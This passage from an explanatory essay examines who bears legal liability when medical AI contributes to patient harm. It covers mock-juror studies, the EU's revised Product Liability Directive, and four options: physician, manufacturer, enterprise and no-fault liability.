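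Liability may also depend on whether the clinician or the AI assesses the case first. In a follow-up experiment published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues again described a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About three quarters of participants sided against the radiologist who had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with about half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. It does not show that patients are safer, and a second reading takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

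Mock jurors decide alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Many lawsuits also settle before they reach a jury. The experiments are good evidence about people's first reactions, which lawyers may consider when they negotiate, but we cannot use them to predict how often radiologists will lose in court. They are also weak evidence about countries where judges decide malpractice cases.

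### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The revised directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones.

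Proving this would normally be very hard for the teacher, who cannot inspect the skin program. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once she has shown that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

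She would still have to show more than a wrong result. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a program to find every melanoma. Missing 5 in 100 melanomas might be acceptable, but missing 30 in 100 pink melanomas and mentioning it only in an appendix looks much more like a defect. The developer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, even if the first version performed well.

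Under the directive, a court must also presume a product defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's oversight rules in Article 14 apply to medical devices, a patient could therefore argue that a program was defective because its design did not let the dermatologist understand its limitations.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped patients with claims based on fault, including claims against hospitals. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against clinicians and hospitals therefore remain subject to each country's own rules.

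The teacher gets help with her evidence if the program itself was defective, but she may have to prove negligence without that help if the program was sound and the hospital allowed only 90 seconds per patient. The developer and the hospital can each argue that the other caused the error, so she may need to sue both.

### Four ways to assign liability

Reformers disagree about who should pay when AI contributes to an injury. One option is to keep the physician liable for every decision she approves. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024. It said that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for how she uses it, and should be able to explain why she did or did not follow its advice. Keeping the physician liable is simple and gives her a reason to stay attentive. But she would have to pay for errors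 that she could not have recognised, which is also the main objection to giving her all the blame.

Manufacturer liability for autonomous output solves part of this problem. If a program discharges patients without a dermatologist's review, the developer is liable for wrong discharges, as a doctor would be for her own mistakes. The American Medical Association supports this for autonomous systems because it considers developers best placed to manage the risk. It also wants organisations to bear the liability if they require clinicians to use an AI system and that requirement prevents the clinicians from limiting harm.

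However, developers could avoid this liability by adding a person. A developer might require a dermatologist to click "confirm" on every discharge and then call the same program assistive. Courts would have to examine how much she could actually review, reviving the dispute the rule was meant to avoid.

Under *enterprise liability*, the hospital pays for all negligent injuries in its care, whether the cause was a doctor, a program or the schedule. The patient has only one party to sue, and the hospital has a strong reason to test programs, give clinicians enough time and negotiate good terms with developers, who could still owe it a contribution. I think this rule suits hospitals best, because they set the pace of work and would have to pay for injuries caused by setting it too fast.

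This arrangement works less well outside hospitals. A doctor with a small practice cannot test software or bargain with a large company, and a patient who renews a prescription from home may have no hospital involved. In Utah, for example, the vendor would have to take the hospital's place.

*No-fault compensation* would pay patients without anyone having to establish who made a mistake. New Zealand already does this for many injuries caused by treatment. The idea is attractive for AI because an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented can still harm a patient. A compensation fund would still have to decide whether the error caused the harm, which is difficult if, for example, a patient's cancer might have spread anyway.

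Critics also fear that a fund would remove the incentive to prevent errors. Whether it does depends on how it is financed. Suppose a skin program misses 20 melanomas and the fund pays $200,000 for each, or $4 million in total. If every developer contributes a flat fee, improving the program would not lower its developer's fee. If each developer instead contributes the amount paid out for its own program's errors, cutting the misses to 10 would save this developer $2 million. But this method requires reliable counts of missed cancers, and developers would have a reason to dispute each one.

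AMIA does not choose between these models in its proposed positions. It asks policymakers to clarify liability after testing how people and AI work together in patient care, and it prefers consistent federal law to different rules in each state. Testing is sensible because it can check each model's assumption about who can prevent errors. If dermatologists with five minutes per patient catch most of a program's mistakes and those with 90 seconds catch almost none, the hospital's schedule causes many of the missed cancers, and the law should give the hospital a reason to change that schedule.
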